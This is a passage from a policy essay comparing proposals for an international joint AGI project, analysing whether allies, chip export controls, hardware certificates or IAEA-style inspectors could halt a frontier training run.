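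The allies would have most influence between training runs. Belfield wants them to begin with a pilot and then decide, roughly every one to two years, whether to pay for the next cluster. An ally that disliked the results could refuse to pay. It would have less influence during a run, because it would already have paid for the machines and leaving would not switch them off.

The national regulator could stop the project's work, but it would also be American. A president who wanted a training run to continue might control the project's main decision-maker, its guards and the agency that had to approve its work. Belfield wants strong oversight by Congress and the courts to prevent misuse, and this oversight could help if they learned about the danger in time.

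### Whether withholding chips can stop a run

Belfield's agreement on chips borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, states do not export nuclear material to countries that do not accept the IAEA's safeguards. Similarly, the parties to the agreement would not supply large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that the AI agency had not found compliant. This form of halt would end, and supply would resume, if the country came into compliance.

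The threat would be serious because so few companies can make these chips. Belfield also argues that chips are hard to stockpile, since each generation is soon out of date. A company that cannot buy new ones therefore falls behind.

This is a good argument about competition, but it does not show that withholding chips could stop dangerous training. Belfield projects that the largest training run could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4, which he dates to 2022, and 2030, or about 3.2-fold a year. Suppose a country has enough chips for the world's largest run when its suppliers cut it off, and all the chips keep working. Suppose also that each year better methods triple what anyone can achieve with the same chips, which is much less than the tenfold estimate in the forum draft.

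| Time since the last delivery | Its largest run compared with the largest elsewhere | What its old chips can achieve compared with the first day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 × |
| One year | 32% | 3 × |
| Two years | 10% | 9 × |
| Four years | 1% | 81 × |

By the second year after chip deliveries stopped, the country could manage only a tenth of the compute used in the largest training runs elsewhere, and would probably have lost the race. But it could train models that would have needed nine times as many chips when deliveries stopped. If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, the country might still reach that level. It could also complete four three-month runs in the first year alone.

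Withholding chips can prevent a new cluster from being built or an existing one from growing, but it cannot stop a training run on chips already delivered. It would work best against countries far from the frontier and worst against a project that has just received its chips.

Withholding chips would be an especially difficult way to halt the joint project, because the United States is both a leading chip supplier and the project's host. The allies make essential parts of the supply chain, and Belfield thinks they could threaten to use them to build a rival project if the United States excluded them. But he doubts the threat would be credible, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence. Even if the allies carried it out, they would only be withholding future machines, not those the project already had.

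Belfield's optional hardware features would go further. With remote enforcement, each chip would need a continuing certificate, much like Petrie's licences. This could end a run on chips already delivered, if someone other than the host issued the certificates. With multiparty control, a frontier run could not start until every party had signed for it cryptographically, which Belfield compares to distributing a veto.

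He proposes these features mainly to deter smuggling, as a later phase of the agreement, and the project could not add them to chips it already owned. Ansari rates multiparty control as speculative, and it would carry the same risk of obstruction as a unanimous vote. If engineers and governments achieved it, the foreign partners would have a way to switch off the chips, and Belfield's plan would depend less on American consent.

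### Red lines and inspectors before a joint laboratory

Belfield's proposal combines a laboratory with an inspectorate. Some advocates of strict international control of AI think the laboratory is a distraction. One campaigner, who helped draft a public call for red lines (limits that no developer may cross), argued this in a 2026 post.

The post distinguishes three projects that people call a CERN for AI. In the first, governments would pause frontier development and merge the leading companies into one laboratory. This would improve safety, but the campaigner considers it unrealistic, partly because the companies' leaders would not accept it. In the second, governments would build a new laboratory to try to catch up, but without a pause it would stay two or three generations behind. In the third, they would set up a safety research centre with no power over what the leading companies do.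 Politicians are most likely to choose the new laboratory, which in the campaigner's view would do little for safety.

The argument assumes that catastrophic risks may be only months or years away, and that the main obstacle to reducing them is a lack of enforcement and political will rather than research. If so, states should agree on red lines by treaty now and then create an inspectorate like the IAEA to verify them. Governments have worked in this order before. The EU passed its AI Act before it had settled every technical threshold, and states agreed on a general convention to protect the ozone layer before they adopted the detailed controls of the Montreal Protocol.

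*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, draws on similar precedents, including the NPT and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The speaker warns against taking too much comfort from these precedents, which make such a treaty seem less outlandish but not routine.

Supporters of a joint laboratory can reject the second premise. If nobody knows how to control an advanced AI system, enforcement alone can only postpone the problem, and somebody has to do the research that would let development resume safely. A piece from Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, points out that no single, coordinated global institution exists to promote or research safer AI. A joint laboratory could fill that gap, but this argument supports a safety centre or a merger under a pause much more than it supports another competitor in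 the race to build AGI.

Others doubt that the nuclear model suits AI. According to Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023), a deep fear of nuclear war was one of the main reasons states founded the IAEA and signed arms control treaties. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons did. Governments have had no comparable demonstration with AI, so they may not agree on where a red line should be.

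Belfield answers that governments already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing models would replace speculation with evidence. He also argues that inspectors can monitor training because it needs enormous data centres, in reply to critics who say that inspectors cannot monitor software. The second reply is stronger, as long as dangerous models need that much compute.

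A further difficulty is that the campaigner would have states sign the treaty before the inspectorate exists, while accepting that they are unlikely to respect red lines unless somebody independent can verify compliance. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectorate. But agreeing on inspections first could take years, and on the campaigner's first premise there may not be enough time. A treaty with provisional red lines and a date by which inspections must begin would be a sensible compromise.

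### Whether an outside inspector could halt a project

Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, contrasts CERN, which mainly does research, with the IAEA, which checks compliance. A project controlled by its member states seems to need an outside body like the IAEA, because its members might be too invested in a training run to judge it fairly. Petropoulos and colleagues propose such a project, a European laboratory whose member countries would have "ultimate control" of it.

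An inspector who can report a violation may not be able to stop it. Chatham House credits the IAEA with an extraordinarily successful record, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. The agency discovered several violations and, except in North Korea, contributed significantly to reversing them. Its inspectors produced evidence, and other governments then put pressure on the state concerned; the inspectors did not shut down reactors themselves. That process can take years, while a training run may last three months.

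The process also needs governments willing to apply the pressure. Belfield thinks the AI agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. These are largely the same states that would join the American project, so an inspector who found a dangerous run would be reporting to governments that had paid for it. They might still act, but they could have done so without an inspector. An agency that also included countries with no stake in the project would be more independent, but the United States would find it harder to accept because the agency's inspectors might spy for a rival.

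An inspector could have more than influence if the project needed a valid certificate for each stage of a run. The run would stop unless the inspector renewed the certificate, and the member states would have to vote to override a refusal. With remote enforcement, the chips could be made to work only with a valid certificate. The inspector would then have a kind of control that the IAEA has never had over a reactor. The project's members would probably insist on a way to appeal.

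### Both proposals in the four test situations

Suppose most of the foreign partners want to stop a training run and the host wants to continue. Under OGI, the foreign partners could replace the board through the company's ordinary rules if they had enough voting shares. The new directors could then stop the run, and the US government would have to take over the company or compel it to continue if it wanted to keep the run going. With share classes like those in the table, the foreign partners could not replace the board. In Belfield's project, they could object, then withdraw their staff and refuse to fund the next cluster, but the current run would go on unless the American regulator intervened.

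Under either plan, the host country could halt development even if the others objected, at least on its own territory. AGI Corp would have to obey American law. A country with one of AGI Corp's data centres could seize it and continue, but Bostrom reserves this for cases in which the United States breaks its promises, which would not include an honest safety halt. If there were several AGI companies in different countries, those outside the United States could carry on. The allies in Belfield's plan might have the weights of earlier models, since he suggests that the project could license finished models to organisations in each participating country. They would have no large joint cluster on which to train the next model, though they could try to build such a cluster without the United States.

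If the United States seized AGI Corp, it would get the data centres and model weights on American soil but would owe compensation, and the parts of the company abroad might survive. Belfield's project would already be in American hands for most purposes, so the United States could take sole control just by no longer consulting its allies and cutting off their access. The allies could keep any finished models they had received under licence and withhold equipment for future chips. Britain was in a weaker position in 1946 than they would be, and had to build its own nuclear weapons programme at great expense.

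A single foreign partner could not order a halt under either plan. A shareholding state could sell its shares, bar the company's products from its market, or publish what it knew. If an ally left Belfield's project, the project could replace Canada's money, but not Dutch chip-making equipment or Taiwanese chips. The Netherlands or Taiwan could therefore delay the next computing cluster on its own by leaving, but could not stop a training run already under way.
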